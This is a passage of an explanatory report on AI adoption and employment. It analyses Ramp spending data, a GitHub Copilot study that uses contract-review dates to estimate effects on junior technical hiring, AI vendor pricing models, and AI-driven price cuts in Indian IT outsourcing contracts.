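Heavy spenders had an average of 26.7 employees and paid AI vendors an average of $33.67 per employee per month, or about $900 a month in total. Their payroll was roughly $280,000 a month (26.7 × $125,683 / 12), so AI cost them about 0.3% of payroll. These totals are approximate because they are products of averages. The firms' AI spending later rose.

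A 10.2% increase in headcount is 2.7 more people at such a firm, who would cost about $342,000 a year at the average salary. The firm initially spent about $11,000 a year on AI. For AI to have caused the hiring, it would have had to help the firm bring in over 30 times that amount just to pay the new staff.

That is possible. At the average salary, an hour of work costs about $60, so a $33.67 subscription pays for itself if it saves each employee 34 minutes a month. If it saves several hours a week, the return is very large. But the numbers also fit a simpler explanation, which is that fast-growing firms both buy AI and hire people.

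A funding round could produce this pattern. Suppose a start-up raises $5 million, subscribes to several AI tools the next month and doubles its staff over the following year. Before the round, its headcount would have looked much like that of a start-up still looking for investors. The study's comparison of earlier trends would therefore not reveal the problem, and the study would attribute growth to AI that was due to the funding. About 34% of adopters had venture capital backing, compared with 9.5% of firms that never adopted. Kharazian himself found that a company's investors are a better predictor of its AI use than its sector is.

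The measure of spending intensity may add to the problem because it divides spending after adoption by headcount before adoption. If a firm with 20 staff is about to hire 20 more and buys licences for all 40, it appears to spend twice as much per person as it really does. The measure also tends to be higher for very small firms, because a five-person company must spend at least $20 per employee to count as an adopter, while a 200-person company can qualify with 50 cents per employee.

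The comparison showed some signs of being imperfect. In three of the 11 months tested before adoption, heavy spenders' headcount already differed significantly from that of later adopters. Chance alone would produce about 0.5 such months on average. Headcounts in neighbouring months are closely related, so one unusual stretch could have caused all three differences, but light spenders showed no such differences.

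The effect was also statistically significant in only one of six sector groups, Information, which includes software, internet and media companies. In one respect this is the study's strongest result, because heavy spenders there gained 13.4% with no warning signs in the earlier months. But Ramp's definition of AI spending includes the computing power and model access that a company uses to run its own AI products. As in the earnings-call data, some adopters may therefore be growing because those products sell well.

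*Advanced Technology Adoption* (2023) found the same kind of selection among US firms that adopted robotics, cloud computing and earlier forms of AI, and warns against assuming that adoption caused later changes in a firm's employment. Raymond and Dillon's study of hiring reduces this problem by using the dates of scheduled contract reviews, which are less likely to depend on a firm's sudden growth.

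### The researchers' defence and the critics' replies

Kharazian and colleagues accept that selection is severe. They argue that comparing early adopters with later ones deals with most of it, and that further controls for growth and firm characteristics did little to improve the match between the two groups before adoption. They also see support in the fact that heavy spenders on AI gained more than light spenders. Kharazian told HCAMag, in *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else*, that many light adopters have only one or two chatbot subscriptions, which they have not integrated into their work.

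Something other than AI could explain why only the heavy spenders grew. They were much smaller than the other group, paid their staff more, and were more likely to be in technology, finance or professional services.

Kharazian suggests that small firms would gain most because a company without a finance or engineering team can use AI to do some of that work. The company can then offer things it could not previously afford to, and hire people as sales increase. In the labour identity, this means that total work, T, grows by more than output per worker, a. The study did not measure sales, so it does not show whether this happened.

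NetChoice, a technology trade association, praised the researchers for being open about selection. Paul Roetzer, who runs an AI consultancy, objects in SmarterX's *True or False* that fast-growing firms have always hired people, and asks whether they are hiring as many as they would have without AI. A company that grows by 40% might now add 30 employees instead of the 300 it would once have added.

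The researchers compared heavy spenders with later adopters to try to answer that question, so Roetzer is wrong to suggest they ignored it. But his objection has merit if later adopters are also hiring less because of AI. They may be using free tools before they start to pay, or may expect to need fewer people soon. The study would then show that heavy spenders hire more than later adopters, but not that they hire more than they would have if AI did not exist.

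Research on start-ups that does not depend on who chose to buy AI reached a different result. In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) ranked US start-ups by how much of their work generative AI could do, based on their tasks before ChatGPT's release. The more exposed start-ups cut staff within two quarters, mainly in junior roles, yet became more productive and moved through funding rounds faster. New start-ups made up for the lost jobs, leaving total employment roughly unchanged. A high exposure score does not show that a start-up used AI, but fundraising and hiring after ChatGPT's release could not have raised the score, because it was based on earlier tasks.

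The study's findings may also be a poor guide to firms that spend far more. The heavy spenders' $33.67 a month is about $404 a year. According to the Atlanta Fed (2026), more than half of surveyed firms expected to spend no more than $200 per employee in 2026, but the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800. Ramp's top 1% now spend about $122,000 per employee a year, nearly as much as the average salary at the study's heavy spenders. Some of these top firms are AI companies buying computing power for their products. But when firms spend that much on AI for their own operations, they have less money for wages, and managers have a much stronger reason to ask whether AI can replace some staff.

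### How freelance work can shrink while headcount grows

The two Ramp studies could both be entirely right. Suppose a company pays freelancers $1,000 a month to write product descriptions. It replaces them with a $30 AI subscription and, because its sales are rising, hires two salespeople. Stevens's study would record substitution, and the headcount study would record growth. The company paid the freelancers from its purchasing budget and never counted them as staff, so its headcount does not fall when they lose the work.

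The firms also differ. Stevens studied companies that were already buying freelance work in early 2022, while the growth in headcount came mainly from small companies in the information sector. Neither study shows how common it is for one company to do both.

Letting a freelance contract lapse is usually easier than dismissing an employee, so freelance spending is a plausible early signal of which tasks AI can take over. It is much weaker evidence of how many employees a firm will need, because freelancers accounted for well under 1% of spending even among firms that used them. Those tasks may also be only a small part of an employee's job. For example, a marketing manager who uses AI to write blog posts instead of commissioning them still has to plan campaigns.

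To test the signal properly, researchers would have to follow the same firms over time and see whether those that replaced freelance writers with AI later hired fewer writers as employees. Ramp and Revelio Labs have much of the data for such a test, but neither study included one.

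## What happens to hiring after a scheduled software contract review

Payment records show when a firm bought AI, but the firm may have bought AI because it was already growing. Raymond and Dillon reduced this problem by using the dates on which large companies review their software contracts. Firms can buy a new AI product more easily at a review than between reviews, so two similar firms may start using the same tool months apart for reasons unrelated to their staffing plans. They found that, a year after a review, firms hired about 8% fewer technical workers than they would have if they were still waiting for one. They found no measurable rise in departures.

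### Why the review dates work almost like a random delay

The vendor in the study is GitHub, which Microsoft owns. GitHub's main product, GitHub Enterprise, lets large companies store code, check changes to it and control who can alter live systems. It is not an AI tool. Every firm in the study used it before January 2023, when GitHub launched the enterprise version of Copilot, its AI coding assistant. Copilot suggests code as a programmer types and answers questions about a company's existing code.

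GitHub and its customers review their contracts about every 12 months. Sales staff meet the customer's procurement team to change the number of licences, look at new features and update terms. A manager who wants a new tool at any other time must get legal, security and budget approval separately. Even simple changes tend to wait for a review. Before Copilot existed, the share of firms adding GitHub licences rose from about 10% to 40% in the two months around a review, and the share cutting them rose from 4% to 14%.

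Raymond and Dillon used each firm's first review date after the Copilot launch, as listed in GitHub's December 2022 customer records. A firm due for review in February 2023 had an early chance to buy Copilot, while one due in November had to wait or buy it separately. The dates mostly depended on the month when a firm had first signed with GitHub, years earlier, so firms could not have chosen them with Copilot in mind.

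The delay was not perfectly random, because GitHub's sales teams had pursued the largest accounts early in the year, so firms with early reviews tended to be bigger. But the early and late groups had very similar hiring rates, departures, recent growth, industries and shares of software engineers. Firms that eventually bought Copilot, by contrast, differed from non-buyers on most of these measures.

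Firms also do not seem to have timed their purchases around an approaching review. Among those without Copilot, about 4% bought it in each month before the review, and the rate jumped only in the review month.

### Fewer hires, but no measurable change in headcount

The study followed 5,414 firms from January 2021 to June 2025. The firms averaged 8,284 employees and together employed about 38% of US programmers and related technical workers. GitHub's records showed which firms held Copilot licences, and Revelio Labs supplied monthly estimates of staff, hires and departures. By the end of the study, 62% of the firms had bought Copilot.

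The table shows the differences between firms 12 months after their review and firms still waiting for one. The figure for job postings covers the fourth quarter after the review.

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms with Copilot | +19.3 points | Yes |
| Technical hires | −7.6% | Yes |
| Technical separations | +2.9% | No |
| Technical headcount | −1.6% | No |
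| Open technical job postings | −14% | No, only at the 10% level |

Economists call the first row the first stage, because it shows whether the review led firms to adopt Copilot. The other rows are the reduced form, which shows how reaching a review affected staffing across all firms, whether or not they bought Copilot.

The timing fits a gradual rollout. The gap in adoption was 8.6 points after six months and more than doubled by the end of the year. Hiring began to fall about five months after the review.

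The study found no clear change in headcount, as would be expected from a fall in hiring of this size. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired 17.7 a month. A 7.6% reduction is 1.35 fewer hires a month, or 16 a year, about 2% of the technical staff. The study could not reliably detect such a small change. Raymond and Dillon calculate that the gap would take about two years to become large enough to detect.

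Firms also kept their job advertisements open for about as long as before. This suggests that they wanted fewer people, since advertisements would have stayed open longer if firms had struggled to find candidates. This evidence is weaker because the time advertisements stayed open had already begun to change before the reviews.

### How much Copilot itself reduced hiring

The 7.6% figure is an average across all reviewed firms, including many whose decision about Copilot did not depend on the review. To estimate the effect of Copilot itself, the study divides the change in hiring by the change in adoption, a calculation known as a Wald ratio:

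θ = ρ / π

Here ρ is the effect of a review on hiring, π is its effect on the share of firms with Copilot, and θ is the effect of Copilot on hiring at firms that adopted it because of the review. Both hiring effects are in log points, which are close to percentages when changes are small. After 12 months, θ is −0.079 / 0.193, or −0.41 log points, a 34% fall in monthly hiring.

The review led about 19 of every 100 firms to have Copilot when they otherwise would not have had it yet. If only those 19 changed their hiring, they must have cut it by about a third to lower the average for all 100 by 7.6%.

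With quarterly data, the ratio is −0.073 / 0.215, or −0.34 log points. This gives the study's headline result, a 29% fall in technical hiring, from about 55 hires a quarter to 39. The estimate is very uncertain. Raymond and Dillon recalculated it 1,000 times with randomly redrawn sets of firms, a method called bootstrapping, and 95% of the results lay between −0.948 and 0.088 log points. That range runs from a 61% fall to a 9% rise, so it includes zero. The numerator, the quarterly effect of a review on hiring, is itself only 1.4 standard errors from zero, compared with 2.1 for the monthly effect.

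The estimates also weakened slightly as the study developed. In slides from July 2026, Raymond and Dillon reported that Copilot reduced hiring of software engineers by 35%, with a range that just excluded zero. The November version estimates a 27% reduction, with a range that includes zero.

The calculation assumes that reviews affect hiring only through Copilot. Dividing by 0.193 multiplies any error from that assumption by about five. If something else about a review reduced hiring by 2%, for example, the estimated monthly effect of Copilot would drop from 34% to about 26%.

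### The junior coding jobs that firms stopped filling

To see which jobs accounted for the fall, the study measured how much coding each of eight technical roles involved. A language model read descriptions of positions that started between 2018 and 2022, without seeing the job titles, and estimated what share of the work was writing, testing or explaining code. The share was 47% for software engineers, 19% for infrastructure engineers and 5% for design engineers, who mostly work on hardware and other physical products.

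Raymond and Dillon found that hiring fell in junior jobs that involve a lot of code. A year after review, junior hiring in the four most code-heavy roles was about 16% lower relative to junior hiring in the other four. This difference is more than three standard errors from zero, which makes it much firmer than the overall 29%. They found no clear sign that hiring fell most in the roles with the most code, as it should have if Copilot replaced coding wherever it occurred, or that junior hiring fell in every role, as it should have if firms were just economising on beginners.

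Among firms that adopted Copilot because of the review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, with a range from a 72% fall to a 1% rise. Hiring of experienced software engineers fell by an estimated 15%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large rise or a large fall.

Firms may hire fewer novices even though, in experiments, novices often gain the most productivity from AI. Higher productivity can reduce the number a firm needs, and junior coding tasks tend to be easier to automate because a manager can specify them separately and check the result. Experienced engineers combine coding with system design and responsibility for work that involves several teams.

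Firms also became choosier when filling experienced software engineering jobs. New recruits were about 1.3 years further past their first degree, and the share with a master's or doctorate rose by 4.7 percentage points. Hiring from outside the firm fell by about 13%, while internal moves into these jobs did not clearly change.

Raymond and Dillon estimate that adopting Copilot reduced the share of junior technical recruits who entered code-heavy roles from 72% to 52%. Some graduates may find work in infrastructure, systems or security instead. A forecaster who counted all technical hires together would miss much of this shift.

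### Testing other explanations

Reviews might coincide with annual budgets, when firms often reset their hiring targets. To test this, the study set each review date a year earlier, before the enterprise version of Copilot existed. These placebo reviews had no significant effect on hiring or departures.

This test is weak because it covers only the first two quarters after each placebo review, and the real effect was clearest later. Two quarters after review, technical hiring was about 5% lower in the real data and 3% lower in the placebo data. Neither figure was statistically significant, and the two are too close to rule out a budget effect. The placebo test is more reassuring for junior software engineers, whose hiring barely changed after the placebo reviews.

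A second test looked at accountants, whom 98% of the firms employed. A general freeze on office hiring would probably have affected them too. Their hiring was 3.5% higher a year after review, a change not significantly different from zero. The July version by Raymond and Dillon gives a standard error of about four points for a nearly identical estimate, so a fall as large as the one in technical hiring is unlikely. That version also found no change for financial analysts. A freeze limited to the IT department is harder to rule out, but it would probably have affected infrastructure engineers too, and the study found no sign of that.

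Another weakness is that the 12-month results depend on a comparison group that is probably fairly small. Reviews are about a year apart, so most firms had one during 2023. When a firm reviewed in June 2023 reached its twelfth month in June 2024, the only firms still waiting were those with unusually late first reviews. Early- and late-reviewed firms had similar hiring trends before their reviews, and allowing for different trends by firm size and industry hardly changed the results, but neither check can show that the late group would have stayed comparable.

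### Why hiring and headcount can give opposite answers

Raymond and Dillon also compared firms that bought Copilot with firms that did not, which is the simpler comparison most researchers have to rely on. After the purchase, adopters' technical hiring was 5.1% lower relative to non-adopters, but their technical headcount was 1.8% higher. Both results were highly statistically significant. A researcher who had only the hiring data might therefore conclude that AI replaces programmers, when the headcount data would suggest that it creates jobs for them.

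The contradiction arises because future adopters had hired unusually fast during the technology boom of 2021. Suppose a firm starts with 1,000 technical staff and loses 20 a month. It hires 40 a month in a boom year, buys an AI tool that has no effect, and then hires 25 a month as the boom fades.

| | Year before purchase | Year after purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Hires per month | 40 | 25 |
| Departures per month | 20 | 20 |
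| Average headcount | 1,120 | 1,270 |

A rival that hires 20 people a month and loses 20 stays at 1,000 employees. Compared with this rival, the adopter's hiring appears to fall by 38% after the purchase and its headcount appears to rise by 13%, though the tool caused neither change. Hiring dropped because the boom ended, and headcount was higher because the people hired during the boom still worked there.

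Measuring from ChatGPT's release instead of each firm's purchase date does not solve the problem. On this measure, adopters' hiring was about 10% lower and their headcount about 7% higher, because the boom and its end had affected adopters more than other firms.

Simple comparisons of hiring can also be unstable. In the July slides, Raymond and Dillon reported almost no difference in adopters' hiring, and a rise of 1.8% after controlling for industry and size. In the November version, the same controls produced a fall of 2.9%. The sample of firms and the employment data changed slightly between the two versions, but the estimate for headcount hardly moved.

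Headcount growth at firms that use AI is therefore weak evidence unless forecasters know how fast those firms were hiring beforehand. A fall in hiring from a boom-time peak is also weak evidence. Comparing firms that had similar hiring histories but got the tool at different times is more informative.

### Why other studies disagree

Researchers at LinkedIn and GitHub found that firms with Copilot had a 3% to 5% higher monthly probability of hiring software engineers than similar firms without it (Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues, 2026, *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers*). The study covered about 26,000 firms from 2018 to 2024, and the increase was 6.6% for entry-level staff, according to Amor's interview with Mar Carpanelli in *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*.

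The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. A firm that goes from hiring ten engineers a month to hiring seven is still just as likely to hire at least one. Raymond and Dillon found no clear change in the probability of hiring any technical workers, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase as large as the one the other team found.

Selection could explain the rest. Baird and colleagues found larger increases at firms that used Copilot more widely, and there was no sign in share prices that adopters had been doing better financially. These checks weaken that explanation, but a firm that expects to grow may also buy more licences. Carpanelli told Amor that early adopters were not a random sample and that the increase in hiring partly reflected their characteristics. Ramp's finding that the heaviest AI spenders added staff faster has a similar weakness.

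Other studies have found declines in junior jobs. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) examined more than 280,000 US firms and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least one job integrating generative AI into its work. Junior employment at adopters fell by about 9% relative to other firms in the six quarters from early 2023, mainly because hiring slowed. Senior employment at adopters kept growing.

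The decline began so soon after ChatGPT's release that Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect firms cut hiring because they expected AI to take over the work. The contract-review study would miss much of such an effect because it measures only the additional change from getting Copilot sooner. If every firm read the same news about AI and hired fewer juniors, hiring would fall at early- and late-reviewed firms alike, and comparing them would not reveal the shared decline.

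Job advertisements show a similar pattern. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) found that US vacancies for junior software developers fell by 14% to 15% relative to senior ones in the year after ChatGPT came out. The decline was concentrated in larger firms and did not occur in mechanical engineering. But the study has no data on which employers used AI. Technical hiring at the firms in the Copilot study had also been falling since March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and junior hiring usually falls more than senior hiring in a slump, so some of the gap might have appeared without AI.

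Small firms may be seeing the same shift. Hong-Yi TuYe, a doctoral student at MIT, studied more than 3,000 start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator. *Is AI taking software jobs or should we blame the Fed*, by tim-at-kintro, reports that start-ups funded after ChatGPT's release added staff more slowly than those funded earlier, mainly because they hired fewer junior engineers. TuYe thinks it is too early to blame AI.

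*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll data to extend the comparison to other occupations. It found that by June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed work. It found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of economy-wide job losses. This study has no data on employers' AI purchases either, so other shocks to the same occupations could explain part of the gap.

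The evidence that junior hiring fell is therefore stronger than the evidence that total employment fell, though not all the studies agree. The two that found growth, one from LinkedIn and GitHub and the other from Ramp, also found it among entry-level workers.

### How much of the hiring slump Copilot explains

At the firms in the study, average technical hiring fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, from 55.3 people a quarter to 39.2. This happens to match the estimated effect of Copilot, but it is a different quantity, because many firms had not adopted the tool. Raymond and Dillon calculated how much of the slump Copilot might explain under three assumptions:

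- Applying the average effect of a review to every firm attributes 10% of the slump to Copilot.
- Counting only the firms that adopted because of their review attributes 19% to it.
- Assuming that all adopters responded as strongly as those firms attributes 51% to it.

The third figure could be too high or too low, because firms keen enough to buy Copilot without waiting for a review may have responded differently. Even if the figure is right, about half the slump had other causes, which may include higher interest rates, over-hiring during the pandemic and changes to the tax treatment of software research.

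These figures do not measure the effect on the whole economy, since people these firms do not hire may find work elsewhere. Crane and Soto (2026) found in *AI and Coder Employment* that total US employment of coders has kept growing since ChatGPT's release, though much more slowly than before. They could not attribute the slowdown to weakness in the industries where coders work.

There is also a historical argument that employment will eventually grow faster again. A report from Boston University, TPRI (2026), calculates that output per software developer (a in the labour identity) rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025, but total software output (T) rose even more, so firms needed more developers. The report argues that a further 50% gain in productivity should have a similar effect, but accepts that demand could stop responding so strongly, as it has in other industries. One year of hiring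 data after a contract review is too little to test this, because companies need time to think of new software and build it.

### Limits of the Copilot evidence

The study covers only Copilot between 2023 and mid-2025, when it mostly completed lines of code and answered questions. Newer agents can carry out a whole programming task. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, found that autocomplete tools raised the number of code changes by 40%, while the cumulative gain with autonomous agents was 180%. But software releases rose by only 30%, because people still had to do other parts of the work. Newer tools may therefore further reduce the need for junior coders without increasing finished output nearly as much as code changes. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that software vacancies have partly recovered but were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level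 in June 2026.

The firms were also unusually large and averaged 47 years old. A younger company might reorganise faster, or use cheaper programming to start more projects and hire more people. The estimates give each firm equal weight, so they describe the typical firm in the sample better than the typical worker.

The employment data are also imperfect, because Revelio Labs relies on online profiles, which people may update late, and some contractors appear as staff. For the 19% of firms that could be checked against annual reports, yearly employment changes in the two sources had a correlation of 0.58. That is good enough to study thousands of firms, but the estimate for any single firm could be quite inaccurate.

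One of the two authors, Eleanor Dillon, works at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft owns the product. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the analysis without GitHub's customer records. Which result would suit Microsoft is unclear, since a finding of lower hiring might attract buyers who want to cut costs but worry programmers. Microsoft also owns LinkedIn, whose researchers reached the opposite conclusion with GitHub's help.

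### Forecasting with renewal calendars

Raymond and Dillon point out that software vendors routinely sell new AI products, upgrades and larger usage allowances through existing contracts. A forecaster with a list of review dates could therefore predict when groups of customers are likely to adopt a new tool, and then watch their hiring over the following year.

Suppose a vendor launches an AI tool just before 1,000 customers like those in the study have their reviews. If the Copilot pattern held, a year later about 190 more of them would have the tool than if they were still waiting for their reviews. Together the 1,000 firms would be hiring about 1,350 fewer technical workers a month. The forecaster should expect little change in the first five months, and might not see a clear fall in headcount for two years.

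Forecasting from review dates would not work well for a single company. A firm that hires 18 people in an average month could easily hire four more or four fewer by chance, which would hide an expected reduction of just over one hire. Review dates also don't show whether a particular customer will buy, so licence or payment records would improve the forecast.

The vendor's sales department has the most complete list of contract review dates, and each customer's procurement office knows its own. A company with payment records, such as Ramp, could infer some of the dates from annual bills. Investors and government statisticians usually have no such list, although public bodies sometimes publish when their contracts end.

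To measure a new tool's effect, and not just predict its adoption, researchers need review dates that were fixed before anyone knew about the tool. Raymond and Dillon used only the first review after Copilot's launch, because a firm's decision about the tool could have influenced the timing of later reviews. The method would also fail if a vendor brought forward the reviews of its most promising customers. And if companies become able to add AI tools at any time with little paperwork, review dates will then have little effect on when companies adopt them.

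## Vendor pitches, prices and contract terms

A renewal date shows when a company is likely to buy AI, and the contract it then signs may show whether it expects to need fewer people. Some AI vendors earn more when a customer employs more staff, while others earn more when their software takes over work from staff. Outsourcing contracts can be more direct evidence, because the customer pays for other people's labour and can ask for less of it.

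### Four ways to charge for AI

Salesforce sells its Agentforce AI agents in several ways. Its *Agentforce Pricing* lists an add-on with unlimited use for $125 per employee per month, credits at $500 per 100,000, and conversations with customers at $2 each. Its *Flex Credits Rate Card* (3 February 2026) charges 20 credits (10 cents) for an action such as looking up an order, and 2 to 16 credits (1 to 8 cents) for most prompts to a language model.

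The company formerly called Intercom charges by outcome for Fin, its customer-service agent. Most outcomes cost $0.99, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, and a customer pays for at most one per conversation. Other vendors market their software as a "digital worker" and may charge a fixed monthly fee for each one, much like a salary.

| Basis of the price | Example | Vendor's revenue if AI takes over work and the customer cuts staff |
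|---|---|---|
| Per user | Agentforce add-on, $125 a month for each employee | Falls |
| Per unit of computing | Agentforce credits for prompts, 1 to 8 cents each | Rises with use |
| Per completed task | Fin, $0.99 for most outcomes | Rises |
| Per "digital worker" | A fixed monthly fee for each agent | Rises if the customer adds agents |

In one of Salesforce's examples, 100 employees each manage three customer cases a day. AI help with these 6,000 cases a month costs $1,800 in credits, while the unlimited add-on for all 100 employees would cost $12,500 a month. Suppose the company finds that 60 people can now handle all the cases. The credit bill stays at $1,800, but the per-user bill drops to $7,500. A vendor that charges per user therefore loses $5,000 a month when its product lets the customer do the same work with fewer people.

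Sierra, a rival whose co-founder Bret Taylor once helped run Salesforce, uses this conflict in its marketing. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* suggests that buyers ask any vendor that charges per user how much the buyer's licence bill will shrink, and says the answer should be "significantly". The argument suits Sierra, which has no per-user revenue to protect, but a company does need fewer licences if AI agents replace some of its users.

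Salesforce has been reducing its dependence on per-user prices. According to the trade site Salesforce Ben, it moved from charging per conversation to charging in credits, and recently added per-resolution pricing for one of its agents. Futurum Group's *Salesforce Announces Flex Credit Pricing* reports that customers can also convert user licences into credits, or credits into licences. In June 2026, Salesforce announced an agreement to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026). These moves would protect its revenue if customers employed fewer people, so they are weak evidence that Salesforce considers this a real possibility. But it may just want a popular product and more ways to sell it.

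Prices differ so much that a company's AI bill is a poor measure of how much work the AI does. Answering a shopper's question about where an order is takes two actions, which cost $0.20 in credits. The same question costs $0.99 if Fin resolves it and $2 under Salesforce's conversation price. A company that spends $10,000 a month could therefore be automating 50,000, about 10,000 or 5,000 such questions, depending on the price it pays. Outsiders often cannot find out which price applies. Sierra, for example, sets its price in a private offer to each buyer, according to its AWS Marketplace listing.

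A fixed price per digital worker is even weaker evidence of how much work is automated, because the vendor decides what counts as a worker. Ten digital workers might do the work of two people or 50.

### When an AI price competes with a wage

Buyers of customer-service AI can easily compare its price with what they pay people. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, O'Reilly of Intercom says that customers often have a good idea of what each resolution costs them when a person handles it. Salesforce also used human pay to justify charging different amounts for different jobs, noting that people might pay a lawyer $300 an hour but a teenager $30 to mow the lawn.

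Suppose a support agent costs an employer $4,000 a month and handles 800 tickets, or $5 per ticket. If AI resolves 50,000 tickets a month at $1 each, the employer pays $50,000 for work that would otherwise cost $250,000 and occupy 62.5 agents. A vendor could fairly cite those figures in its pitch, but they probably overstate how much labour the employer will save.

A company can be billed for an outcome even if the customer's problem was not solved or a person had to solve it. Under the terms Sher describes, Fin bills for a resolution if the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. This includes a frustrated customer who gives up, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. Fin also bills when it follows a procedure that the company using it has designed to end in a handoff to a human agent. It does not bill when a customer asks for a person,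 and it refunds the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. Fin also reports a resolution rate that leaves out these planned handoffs. That rate is a better guide to the labour saved than the bill is, but it still counts customers who silently gave up.

The tickets that AI resolves also tend to be the easy ones. Suppose the employer has 125 agents and 100,000 tickets a month, and the vendor bills for 50,000 of them. Of these, 5,000 go on to a human agent anyway, and another 5,000 come from customers who gave up or would never have contacted a person. The other 40,000 would have taken agents half as long as an average ticket. AI has saved the equivalent of 20,000 average tickets, which is the work of 25 agents rather than 62.5. The employer pays the vendor $50,000 and saves $100,000 in wages, which is still a good deal but much less than the pitch implied.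 These proportions are invented, and a forecaster would need the buyer's own records to replace them.

The employer could cut even those 25 jobs without layoffs. If 2% of the agents leave each month and the employer does not replace them, the team shrinks from 125 to 100 in about 11 months. If the number of tickets grows by a quarter, the employer still needs 125 agents. Without AI it would have needed 156, so AI has substituted for 31 workers even though headcount hasn't changed.

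Wages differ between countries much more than software prices do. At an outsourcing centre where an agent costs $800 a month and handles the same 800 tickets, each ticket costs $1, so an AI priced at $1 per ticket saves nothing. The same AI price can therefore threaten jobs at a company's head office before it threatens jobs at its overseas supplier. Cutting the AI's price from $1 to $0.50 would make little difference at the head office, where agents already cost five times as much as the software, but could be decisive at the supplier.

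### Pitches that name headcount

Artisan, a start-up that sells an AI sales agent called Ava, spent $2 million on billboards in San Francisco and New York that read "Stop hiring humans". In *Why we put "stop hiring humans" on billboards* (Carmichael-Jack, 2026), the chief executive says the slogan referred to tedious parts of sales work, such as sending mass emails and building contact lists, and that people should still make the phone calls. Artisan dropped the slogan in August 2026 and announced that it was hiring its first human business development representative, a junior salesperson who makes first contact with potential customers.

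Artisan was hiring people while it ran its "Stop Hiring Humans" billboards. It had 35 employees and was looking for another 22, some of them in sales, according to IBTimes UK's *'Stop Hiring Humans' Billboards Spread Across US Cities*. Its chief executive, Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, told a reporter that the slogan "was mostly just for attention".

Under Spence's test, the campaign's cost does not make its message more credible, because a shocking billboard could attract as much attention for a vendor whose software replaced nobody as for one whose software replaced whole teams.

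Carmichael-Jack's more reassuring claims also deserve caution. He says that every customer he has watched had more people in its sales and marketing teams after a year with Ava. He gives no figures and no comparison with similar companies, and companies that buy sales software are often trying to expand, so they might have hired anyway. In the same essay, he predicts that one representative working with Ava will outperform most companies' entire teams. He says customers should get five times the output from their current staff rather than the same output from a fifth of them. But if output per person rose fivefold, a company that could use only twice as much sales outreach would need 40% of its team, by the labour identity.

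Vendors have two audiences inside each customer. The manager who approves the purchase may want a smaller wage bill, while the employees who must use the product want to keep their jobs. Salesforce (2025) addressed both in one announcement, promising "limitless digital labor capacity" and describing people and AI agents working together.

Pitches can still show what vendors think buyers want. Carmichael-Jack says the billboards brought in millions of dollars in annual revenue, which suggests that the prospect of hiring fewer people attracted some customers. But a pitch becomes much better evidence about a particular company once that company acts on it. If a finance department approves an AI purchase because it will avoid 20 hires, and removes those posts from next year's budget, the company's managers will have to explain why if the saving doesn't appear.

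### IT outsourcing contracts

Many companies pay Indian IT firms to write, test and maintain their software. Traditionally the price depended on how many engineers worked on a project and for how long, so clients who demanded a lower price were often asking for less labour.

Some customers now make that demand before their contracts come up for renewal. In *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle*, Dhruvaraj (2026) reports that clients are asking for price cuts of 25% to 30%, more work at the same price, or a share of the gains. Biswajit Maity, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says such renegotiations are becoming more common but are not yet widespread. They mostly involve large companies that can measure how much time AI saves.

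A 25% to 30% price cut does not mean that the supplier needs 25% to 30% fewer people. Dhruvaraj gives the example of three engineers doing work that used to take five. Suppose each engineer costs the supplier $16,000 a month and the client negotiates a 28% reduction from the original price of $100,000.

| | Original contract | Lower price, AI works | Lower price, AI doesn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
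| Engineers | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Monthly wage cost | $80,000 | $48,000 | $80,000 |
| Monthly price | $100,000 | $72,000 | $72,000 |
| Supplier's profit | $20,000 | $24,000 | −$8,000 |

If AI works, the supplier uses 40% less labour and its profit rises, so the price cut understates the fall in employment. If AI does not help, the supplier still needs all five engineers and loses money. The client's accounts would look the same in both cases, so a forecaster would need the supplier's staffing figures or profit margin to tell them apart.

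Some suppliers may be pricing contracts on productivity gains they won't achieve. *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts*, a Reuters investigation (Ishwarbharath B, Abhirami G and Suresh, 2026), quotes Mohit Joshi, chief executive of Tech Mahindra, as saying that competitors are assuming productivity gains of 70% to 80% over five to seven years. If output per engineer rises by that much, the same work needs 41% to 44% fewer engineers. Joshi called some of his competitors' behaviour irrational. He has an interest in saying so, since his company loses business to lower bids, but Infosys has also walked away from contracts it considered unprofitable.

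Across the industry, the effect on revenue is much smaller than the price cuts clients demand. The broker Nomura forecasts that price cuts linked to AI will lower Indian IT revenue by 3% to 4% in the financial year ending March 2027 (webindia123, *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27*, 2026). If suppliers agreed to cuts of 25% to 30% on some contracts and none on the rest, a fall of that size would mean only about 10% to 16% of their revenue had been repriced. Nomura thinks the pressure could start to ease within two or three quarters, but more contracts will come up for renewal, so the total effect could grow even if clients stop asking for larger discounts.

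The total value of new contracts, which IT companies announce every quarter, can also mislead. Business Standard's *Large TCVs mask weakness in small deals at leading Indian IT companies* (2026) found that large contracts were keeping the totals up while weak spending and AI-related price pressure hurt smaller projects. Contracts are also getting shorter, which lowers the total even when the vendor does the same amount of work each year. A five-year contract at $20 million a year counts as $100 million, but a three-year renewal at the same annual price counts as $60 million.

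### Payment by results, and what suppliers did with their staff

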